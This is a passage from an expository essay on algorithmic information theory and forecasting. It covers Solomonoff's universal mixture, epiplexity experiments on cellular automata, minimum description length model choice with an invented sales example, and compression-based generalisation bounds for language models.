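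Suppose a detector records a 0 or a 1 every second, each with probability one half. Naming the branch that contains a particular record then takes one more bit every second. This part of the address becomes longer than Hutter's address for a person in less than two minutes, and reaches 31.5 million bits after a year. The forecaster's data grow at the same rate, so if we count these bits in K(μ), the bound remains vacuous however long the forecaster watches.

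We can avoid this by leaving the outcomes to chance. For theories that give probabilities, Hutter replaces the total length with

length of the universe program + length of the observer program + log₂( 1 / P(data) )

where P(data) is the probability that the two programs together give to the observations. The last term is the theory's log loss. Hutter points out that it adds a huge number of bits to every modern theory, however elegant the laws are. But, as with the fair coin, these bits do not count towards regret.

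In *Law without law*, Müller (2019) considers this combination of simple laws and complex outcomes typical of physics. In his example, an experimenter measures one particle's spin alternately along two axes at right angles. Each measurement makes the next one completely unpredictable, so the results are equivalent to tosses of a fair coin, and the complexity of the record is almost certainly close to its length.

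*Algorithmic Information Theory* summarises a theorem by Brudno that generalises this to ergodic processes, which are random processes whose long-run averages are the same in almost every run. The complexity of almost every record of such a process grows at the entropy rate, which is the average log loss per step of someone who knows the process.

However, leaving history to chance makes the address harder to define. Star number 10^22 is a different star in each branch, and in most branches it may have no inhabited planet. An observer program can instead look for a kind of place, such as a planet with cameras, but then it must include a description of that kind of place. If it specifies too little, P(data) is small, and the missing part of the address adds to the forecaster's log loss on the early observations.

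In his own theory, Müller assumes no external world and postulates that algorithmic probability, in effect the universal mixture, determines what any observer will see next. He proves that for every computable μ, the observer's chances converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)). This lower bound is 1,024 times as large for a law that is 10 bits shorter, so he expects observers to find simple laws. He does not know whether the chances always converge to those of some computable law.

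In this theory, the computation that a short program for μ carries out is what an observer calls the external world. A "locator function" reads the observer's state from that computation. One can use this way of counting without accepting Müller's postulate, because his K(μ), like Hutter's total, has to cover both the world and a way to find the observer in it.

### A simple truth or a strong benchmark

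Many random events leave lasting results. Chance mutations determined parts of every genome, and accidents of history settled which sounds mean "dog" in English and where a coastline bends. These outcomes are already fixed when anyone makes a forecast. One can define μ to treat them as random or to include them as facts, and the meaning of the error bound depends on that choice.

Suppose chance long ago fixed one of two possible letters at each of 1,000 sites in a species' genome. A laboratory now reads one site at a time, chosen at random, from different members of the species. The forecaster sees the number of the site and predicts the letter. (All members have the same letter at each site.)

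If we treat the letters as random, μ is a rule that makes the first reading of each site a fair coin toss and has later readings repeat the result. Suppose this rule takes 100 bits to describe (an invented length). If we instead write the letters into μ, it needs the same instructions plus a table of 1,000 patternless bits, so K(μ) is about 1,100.

One benchmark is a forecaster who knows the table and never makes a mistake. The other is a forecaster who knows only the rule and loses 1 bit the first time each site comes up. The averages in the results table are for the second forecaster.

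| Readings so far | Total log loss, knowing only the rule | Chance that the next guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 bits | 45% |
| 1,000 | 632 bits | 18% |
| 5,000 | 993 bits | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 bits | 0.002% |

The universal mixture loses at most 100 bits more than this forecaster, however long the readings continue. Yet after 100 readings, both are still wrong almost half the time on the next site. The mixture's regret is small only because this forecaster also lacks the table. Compared with a laboratory that already has the table, the mixture's regret is at least 95 bits after 100 readings, averaged over the possible genomes, and eventually reaches about 1,000 bits.

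Both choices of μ put the same limit on the mixture's total log loss. With the rule, the limit is 100 bits of regret plus the 1,000 bits that the benchmark loses. With the table, it is 1,100 bits of regret plus nothing. Redefining the truth moves 1,000 bits from one column to the other, and the forecaster has to learn them either way. (The inequality for approximations gives the same result, with the rule as a simple approximation to the table.)

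How much this matters depends on how often the same facts recur. With 10,000 readings of 1,000 sites, the forecaster soon makes up for the errors it made while learning the letters. If the laboratory read every site only once, each reading would be as unpredictable as the first, even though the regret relative to the rule would still be small.

The choice matters more for larger accidents, such as the human genome, which has about 3 billion letters, or up to 6 billion bits. If μ contained all of them, the theorem would guarantee an average squared error below 0.01 only after about 416 billion bits of data, or 52 gigabytes. A full table of the Earth's accidents would also include every other genome, every language and every coastline.

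A forecaster at the other extreme knows the exact laws, the initial state and how to find one newspaper archive, but treats the whole history of the Earth as chance. This forecaster would make the best possible use of every page, and the mixture would fall behind by no more than the length of the two programs. But both would have to learn English from the archive, so their forecasts for the first few pages would be poor.

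For the forecaster with four hundred monthly sales figures, the lowest estimates for the laws and the address add up to 500 + 111 = 611 bits. With 6,400 bits of data, the theorem then limits the average squared error to 0.066, which is better than blind guessing on a predictable source. With Hutter's guess of 16,000 bits for the laws, the theorem guarantees nothing. Even the 0.066 limit compares the mixture only with someone who knows physics and where to find the accounts, but has never heard of the firm, its customers or its country. A business wants to know how the mixture compares with an experienced analyst.

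Such an analyst has already learned many of these accidents. A forecaster can catch up by starting from a large record of similar firms, as in the earlier example, but almost none of that improvement comes from the laws of physics.

### Programs that nobody can run

So far, the comparison has assumed that the forecaster can carry out any calculation. Hutter likewise ignores running time when he judges a theory of everything. Müller argues that Solomonoff induction would find the probabilistic laws of nature automatically, and he calls it a formal analogue of the scientific method. But he adds that accurately simulating the Earth's statistics may never be possible in practice, even if a program for it exists.

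The obstacle appears even in small systems. The most direct way to simulate quantum particles on an ordinary computer is to store one number for each joint state. A system of 402 two-state particles has more than 10^121 joint states, and *The Observer World* gives 10^121 as the limit on the operations any physical observer could perform. A drop of water contains more than 10^21 molecules. Physicists have much faster methods for many systems, but these depend on approximations or special features of those systems.

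Schmidhuber (2000), in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, distinguished theories that favour the most compact description of the universe from those that favour the fastest way of computing it. The speed prior later applied the second idea to prediction. The two criteria can select very different models, because the fastest useful model is often much longer than the shortest exact one.

In weather forecasting, for example, the basic equations for the motion of air fit on a page, but a working model can run to more than a million lines of code. At 30 characters a line, that is 240 million bits before compression, or 1,500 times the length of Hutter's hypothetical C program for the whole universe. Some of the code speeds up the calculation, and some approximates processes that would take too much computation to simulate, such as individual clouds, which are smaller than the model's grid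 cells. The model also needs a huge set of measurements to describe today's weather.

Biologists and economists cannot start from particles either. They describe cells, species, firms and prices, and each needs its own facts and rules. Many of those rules may in principle follow from the laws of physics and accidents of history, but the forecaster has to store them because nobody can derive them in time.

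### Short rules that look random

Whether a short program is useful therefore depends on the observer's computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes this into account. Among all the programs that finish within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

length of the program + expected log loss of its predictions

The epiplexity of the data is the length of this program, and the time-bounded entropy is the program's expected loss. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can use, and the entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. Fair coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and high entropy. A strict alternation of 0s and 1s has very little of either.

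The amount of information an observer needs in practice can be very different from the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Hutter mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that a short program generates all the seemingly random outcomes in physics. Anyone who found this program could predict every outcome, but a short program can exist without any realistic way to find or use it.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long sequence that no fast program can tell apart from coin tosses. Suppose the seed has 256 bits, the generator's program takes 2,000 bits, and the output is a million bits long. K(μ) is then at most about 2,256, so the universal mixture guesses wrong at most about 2,256 times. If the generator is secure, every fast predictor is wrong about 500,000 times. Finzi and colleagues prove that such output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost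 no epiplexity. No one has proved that secure generators exist, though most of modern cryptography assumes they do.

Finzi and colleagues also ran experiments on cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off, that change step by step. A cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next state for each of the eight possible combinations, so 8 bits can specify any of the 256 rules.

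In one experiment, neural networks had to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps of a cellular automaton. They learned rule 15 quickly because it produces simple periodic patterns. They made no progress on rule 30, which has low epiplexity and very high time-bounded entropy. On rule 54, where the data had high epiplexity, they kept improving slowly as they received more computing power. All three rules have the same length, so their description lengths did not indicate how hard each one would be to predict.

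In Rule 54, too, a longer program can replace a slow one. The rule produces small patterns that move along the row and collide in regular ways. A network with little computing power did best by predicting the final row directly, which probably required it to learn many of these patterns and their collisions. Epiplexity rose with computing power until, above a threshold, a network that calculated the intermediate rows one by one did better. The total description length and the epiplexity then fell abruptly, probably because this network had learned the short rule itself.

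Few forecasters reach such a threshold. Finzi and colleagues expect more computing power to reveal more structure in natural data, except at extraordinarily high levels. They accept that a direct simulation of physics might be a much simpler model of the same data, but think it would need more computing power than any physical observer could have.

### Reconstructing what one did not see

Past accidents create a further problem when the observer sees only their effects. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues applied rule 30 for four steps to a random row of 32 cells. They hid the first h cells of the starting row and trained a network to predict the result. The network's loss fell to h bits, the lowest possible, but the computing power it needed grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if it tested all 2^h possibilities for the hidden cells.

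The program that generated the data started with the hidden cells, so it never had to solve this problem. A forecaster who knows the laws of physics and sees a few traces of the past has to work backwards, like a reader trying to identify a murderer whom the author chose before writing the clues. The laws are short and the traces may contain enough information, but the search can still take too long.

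*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies this distinction to markets. A learner that has the code of a market simulator may have almost no structure left to learn from the simulated prices, while one that sees only the prices may have to discover how forced sales lower prices and trigger further forced sales. Real markets may be partly deterministic too, but investors do not have the code and could not run it in time even if they did.

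*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes a similar point about the use of AI in physics. A fixed calculation cannot add information in Kolmogorov's sense, beyond the few bits that describe the calculation. But it can reveal structure that a limited system could not otherwise extract, as when decrypting a message makes it readable.

### Measuring structure in real data

Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity for real data by training neural networks. The simplest method adds up how far the loss at each training step is above the final loss. A network has absorbed a lot of structure if it keeps improving for a long time, and little if it improves quickly and then stops, or never improves.

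One comparison of web text, chess games and small images used the same amount of computing power for each. In all three, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess. The images had the most total information but the least epiplexity, because over 99 per cent of their information was unpredictable detail in the pixels.

Their formulas also show how the structure that these networks can extract grows with the amount of data. If the loss falls with more training data according to a power law with exponent β, as researchers often find, the structure extracted from D units of data grows in proportion to D^(1−β), given enough computing power. With an exponent of 0.3, the networks can extract about 126 times as much structure from a thousand times as much data. The complexity of the true environment, by contrast, is fixed. A forecaster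 who has to use models of this kind may therefore never reach the point where the model is complete and only noise remains.

These figures depend on the method used. A better kind of model might capture the same structure in fewer bits, just as the right 8-bit rule replaced a long list of moving patterns. Finzi and colleagues also tried a more rigorous method, which encodes the trained network explicitly. The simple method typically gave figures several times as large, although both usually ranked the datasets in a similar order. The rigorous method is 2 to 10 times slower, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method naturally provides a training signal that takes little compute.

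The theory also proves much less than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if secure cryptography is possible, the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a billion bits of data, that is only about 30 bits, up to a constant factor, while a working weather model needs many millions of bits.

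## What description length can guide in practice

Nobody can calculate the complexity of the true environment, but a forecaster can measure the length of any written model. People disagree about whether Solomonoff's theory helps forecasters use that measurement.

### The universal prior as a gold standard

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems", a phrase that Sterkenburg quotes when he sets out the case for it. On this view, the universal mixture could be a standard for prediction even though nobody can run it, just as philosophers describe perfectly rational reasoners, whom no human can match, to say what better reasoning would be.

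Defenders also use the ideal to explain why simplicity helps. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Leon Lang assumes only that some program generated our history and that, as far as we know, its bits are random. Short programs then dominate, as they do when the mixture is defined by coin flips.

The ideal also suggests that more computing should improve prediction. A longer search through programs can raise the lower bound on a record's probability but never lower it, so the total log loss can only fall or stay the same (before we scale the forecasts up to add to 1). Sterkenburg grants that this may be a fair high-level picture of machine learning, which has improved as computers have become more powerful. Hutter and his co-authors explicitly aimed at this ideal in their work on networks trained on random programs.

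Lang is more cautious about applying it, and calls real-world prediction with Solomonoff induction "fairly intractable".

### Why "approximate it" excludes nothing

Sterkenburg objects that any computable method counts as an approximation of some universal mixture. For example, a method might predict that this year's sales will equal last year's. We can design a universal machine that runs this method on its short programs and everything else only on programs above a certain length. If we search only the programs up to that length, the approximation is exactly the method we started with. So the claim that machine learning is approaching the ideal would be true whatever methods researchers had developed.

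The advice to approximate the mixture is little better. The mixture is special because it learns every computable environment, and by Putnam's argument no computable approximation does. We can't tell from the theory which approximation will best predict the next thousand observations. Sterkenburg thinks the advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks whether that required so much mathematics.

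Any predictor can be described as preferring simplicity in some code, because an outcome with probability p can have a codeword of about −log₂ p bits. A defender's advice to give simpler hypotheses more weight therefore doesn't tell us which predictor to use. For example, a forecaster who gives a 90 per cent probability to each bit differing from the last needs about 15 bits to encode 100 alternations and 332 bits to encode 100 repetitions. For a forecaster who gives the same probability to each bit repeating the last, these lengths are reversed. Both prefer short descriptions, but they make opposite predictions about the next bit.

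The defence is partly right. More computing does reduce the total loss on a fixed machine, but the theory gives no rate, and another year of searching might not reduce it at all. Including more hypotheses is also good advice, because we can calculate the most it can add to the loss. If a forecaster gives a new model 1 per cent of the prior, the total log loss can rise by at most 0.015 bits, and it can never exceed the new model's loss by more than about 6.6 bits. However, this holds for any Bayesian mixture, and someone still has to think of the model.

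Sterkenburg is therefore right that the guidance comes from an ordinary inductive bias. His argument doesn't count against measuring description length in a code we choose openly and in advance, because such a code makes the bias explicit and we can calculate its consequences.

### Choosing a model by its total length

The Finnish information theorist Jorma Rissanen turned this into a statistical method in 1978, now called minimum description length. In its two-part form, one chooses the model that minimises

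bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data using the model

The second term is the model's log loss on the data, so this is the same total that earlier gave an upper limit on the mixture's loss.

Suppose the sales forecaster notes only whether each of the 400 months met its target, and 240 did. Of the 240 months that followed a success, 168 were successes too. Of the 160 that followed a failure, only 72 were successes. (The forecaster also knows how the month before the record turned out, and all the data are invented.)

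The forecaster is deciding whether to use one success rate for all months or two rates, one for months after a success and one for months after a failure. For comparison, the forecaster also considers a fair coin and a model with eight rates, one for each possible sequence of outcomes in the previous three months. It takes 2 bits to specify which of the four models is used and 5 bits to specify each rate.

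| Model | Model bits | Data bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 2 | 400.0 | 402.0 |
| One rate | 7 | 388.4 | 395.4 |
| Two rates | 12 | 370.6 | 382.6 |
| Eight rates | 42 | 366 | 408 |

The second rate adds 5 bits to the model's description and shortens the encoding of the data by about 18. Under a prior that weights models by description length, this 13-bit difference makes the two-rate model thousands of times as probable as the one-rate model. The eight-rate model fits the past data best, but its six additional rates add 30 bits to the description and save less than 5 bits on the data, about what they would save by fitting noise.

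With only 100 months of data in the same proportions, the totals are 102.0 bits for the coin, 104.1 for one rate and 104.6 for two, so the coin gives the shortest description. If the forecaster states each rate to three digits instead of five, the two-rate model becomes the shortest, at 101.4 bits. When totals differ by only a bit or two, the ranking depends on the code as well as the data.

Prequential coding avoids choosing the number of digits by predicting each month from the earlier ones and adding up the log losses. With Laplace's rule for each rate, the 400 months take 392 bits with one rate and 377 with two, not counting the 2 bits that name the model. This favors two rates slightly more strongly than before.

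### A guarantee that one can calculate

Description length can also limit how badly a model will do on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss on new examples ≤ average loss on the n training examples + Δ · √( (L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

where L is the model's length in bits and Δ is the range of the loss, which is 1 for an error rate.

The proof starts with a single model chosen in advance. By a standard inequality, the probability that its average loss on n independent examples is more than ε below its expected loss is at most e^(−2nε²/Δ²). But people choose models after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every model at once. We therefore divide the permitted failure probability δ among the models, giving a model of L bits the share δ · 2^(−L). If no codeword is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²/Δ²) equal to a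 model's share and solving for ε gives the last term of the formula.

These shares are the weights of a universal prior with L in place of K. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) calls its prior a Solomonoff prior.

Unlike Solomonoff's bound, this one uses the length of the forecaster's own model, so the forecaster can calculate it without knowing the true environment, which need not be computable. But the basic formula requires independent examples from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't apply to monthly sales.

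Ignoring the small δ term, the bound guarantees an error rate below 100 per cent for a model with no training errors if L is less than about 2.9n. For the guarantee to beat coin tossing on a balanced yes-or-no question, L must be below about 0.72n. Guaranteeing a gap between training and expected error of less than 10 percentage points takes about 35 examples per bit, and less than 5 points takes about 139.

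Even a short prompt for a language model can be too long to give a useful bound. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that bounds with uninformative priors can be vacuous on small datasets because there are so many possible prompts. A prompt of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 312 bits if all tokens are equally likely. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula allows a gap of more than 100 percentage points. Knowing what useful prompts look like can tighten the bound. If a language model fixed in advance can encode the same prompt in 60 bits, because it reads like ordinary English, the gap shrinks to 47 points.

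### Results for large language models

The same approach works for a large model adapted to a new task. The original model counts as part of the decoder, so only the adaptation needs describing. Lamb and colleagues studied models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. For one judge with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, they reduced the adaptation to one 2-bit number per layer, or 64 bits in all. The usual format also stores a 16-bit scale for every layer, which brings the total to 576 bits, but sharing one scale across all layers reduces the total to 80 bits.

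With a hypothetical 10,000 labelled examples, the simple formula would give a gap of about 14 percentage points for the longer description and 6 for the shorter. Both calculations include a few bits to mark where the description ends. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula. The shared scale gave the best guarantee in all 40 combinations of five judges, four benchmarks and two kinds of loss. The length of the adaptation mattered more than the size of the original model.

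Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied the method to a 4-billion-parameter model trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. They trained a teacher without restricting its size, then trained a very compact adaptation to imitate it. The formula's penalty depends only on the length of the final description, so the search for that description can be arbitrarily elaborate. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy, and higher than the original model's accuracy in all four subject areas. The description of a standard adaptation of the same model was too long to give any useful guarantee.

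Bounds for entire language models are harder to obtain because the description must cover everything the model learned. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first useful bounds, treating each document as one example. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), those bounds held only for models so compressed that they wrote ungrammatical text. The 2024 paper treated each token as an example instead, which gave it far more examples, and obtained bounds for models with 70 billion parameters.

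*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) improves the formula for tokens, which are not independent of each other. The new formula bounds the average loss when one redraws each next token but keeps the real text before it. In the paper's typical case, a model has 20 training tokens per parameter and needs 3 bits per parameter to describe. Its training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), and the formula adds at most 1.8. The guaranteed loss is therefore at most about 3.8 nats, compared with about 11 for guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens. The model gives the correct token a probability of about 14 per cent in training (as a geometric mean), and the bound guarantees about 2 per cent.

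A code that stores a fixed number of bits per parameter has the same length no matter how much the model has learned. Prequential coding avoids this by describing the training data, but it also uses bits on every unpredictable detail in the data. For models with 100 million parameters, the prequential code was longer than the uncompressed parameters.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a much shorter code. A student model generates a numbered list of candidate training texts, and a teacher trained on real data picks one. The code records only the number of the chosen text. The average number of bits this takes is roughly the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is small when the two models nearly agree. Anyone with the code can regenerate the same texts and repeat the student's training without the teacher.

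The table compares three of these results. The sizes for Qiu and colleagues and for Zhu and colleagues are estimates worked out backwards from their formulas and reported gaps.

| Source | What the code describes | Compressed size | Training data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finzi and colleagues | a whole model, typical case | 3 bits per parameter | 20 tokens per parameter | 1.8 nats per token |
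| Qiu and colleagues | a whole model, 247 million parameters | at most about half a bit per parameter | 4.9 billion characters | 0.26 nats per character |
| Zhu and colleagues | an adaptation of a 4-billion-parameter model | about a kilobyte | 0.44 to 2.5 million problems | 6 to 11 percentage points |

The first two gaps are not directly comparable, because guessing uniformly among the 96 characters in the second case loses only 4.6 nats. When Qiu and colleagues fixed the data at 2 billion characters and increased the model from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats. Both figures are well below the roughly 3 nats lost by predicting each character from its overall frequency.

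Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. This fits the defenders' expectation that more computing allows better compression, but the result depends on a particular network design, training method and kind of data. The guarantee covers the student but not the teacher. Producing the code would take far too long, because the number of candidates to search grows exponentially with the KL divergence. The bound needs only the code's length, which the team calculated without producing the code.

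### Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

These bounds show that trained networks can have short descriptions, but they don't explain why training finds such networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, looked for the reason in the networks' behaviour before training. They used functions that give a yes or no for each of the 128 settings of seven switches. Each function corresponds to a string of 128 bits, so there are 2^128 of them.

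The team set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded the function it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity with a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The team could weaken this bias by increasing the spread of the random parameters, without changing the network's design.

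They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 settings until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2^64 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance. Networks with the strong preference for simplicity did well when the target function was simple. Networks with the weaker preference did significantly worse on those targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones.

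A modest change in the preference for simplicity matters so much because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity gets a similar share of the total probability. Mingard and colleagues found this pattern in the strongly biased network. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 would together be about 65,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 20. In the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this did not offset the much larger number of complex functions.

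The measured preference, combined with Bayes' rule, also predicted fairly accurately how complex the trained networks' functions would be. On two standard image datasets, accuracy again fell as the preference for simplicity weakened. However, the team had to use a different measure of complexity for these datasets, and the systems were too large for them to repeat the full Bayesian calculation.

Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, since a network can represent nearly every hypothesis but is strongly biased toward simple ones, and they suggest exploring the connection. Lang draws a similar analogy between random parameters and random programs, and he thinks it might become close if training resembles Bayesian updating. Sterkenburg considers the experimental finding interesting and possibly significant, but he doubts that calling this bias a stand-in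 for the universal prior helps. Mingard's team identified one inductive bias, which matches one type of compression, and Sterkenburg thinks the next step is to ask what kinds of data it suits.

The experiment supports Sterkenburg on this point. Both the strongly and the weakly biased networks count as approximations of some universal mixture, so the theory cannot explain why one generalises better. The invariance theorem also cannot show that the Lempel–Ziv measure is close to Kolmogorov complexity here, because these functions are only 128 bits long, shorter than even the smaller of Tromp's translation limits.

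The theory still helped researchers decide what to measure, because a theorem about random programs led them to expect probabilities to fall roughly as 2^(−K). Whether the preference for simplicity helps depends on the data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), an earlier paper from the same line of research, notes that this bias may improve predictions for structured data but will probably worsen them for more random data.

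### Checks before relying on a short description

Anyone who cites a short description as evidence should be able to name the code and show that they fixed it before seeing the data. The code includes any pre-trained model that the decoder uses. If that model has already seen the test examples, an 80-bit adaptation proves nothing, because the answers may be stored in the model, whose length isn't counted. Choices made along the way also add to the description length. Lamb and colleagues add log₂ of the number of configurations, rounded up, so picking the best of 1,000 settings adds 10 bits. Repeating the comparison in a second reasonable code is also worthwhile. If the preferred model changes, as it did with 100 months of sales, there are too few data to decide.

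The next check is to compare the model's length with the amount of data. For an error rate, 35 independent examples per bit is a useful minimum if a gap of 10 percentage points between training data and new data is acceptable. Near-copies of one document do not count as independent examples. The guarantee no longer holds when the source of the data changes. Zhu and colleagues say that theirs fails in a new domain without labelled examples from it.

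Finally, the guaranteed error rate has to be lower than a trivial predictor's. If 95 per cent of a system's answers are safe, a judge that calls everything safe is wrong 5 per cent of the time, so a guaranteed error rate of 8 per cent is useless even though it is not vacuous. For an adapted model, the natural comparison is the original model.

In the sales example, the two-rate model beats the coin by 19 bits, which is strong evidence that one month's result is related to the next. Its best guesses are wrong in 144 of the 400 months, compared with 160 for always predicting success. Always predicting a repeat of last month's result makes the same 144 errors, so the model is worth having only if the forecaster needs probabilities.
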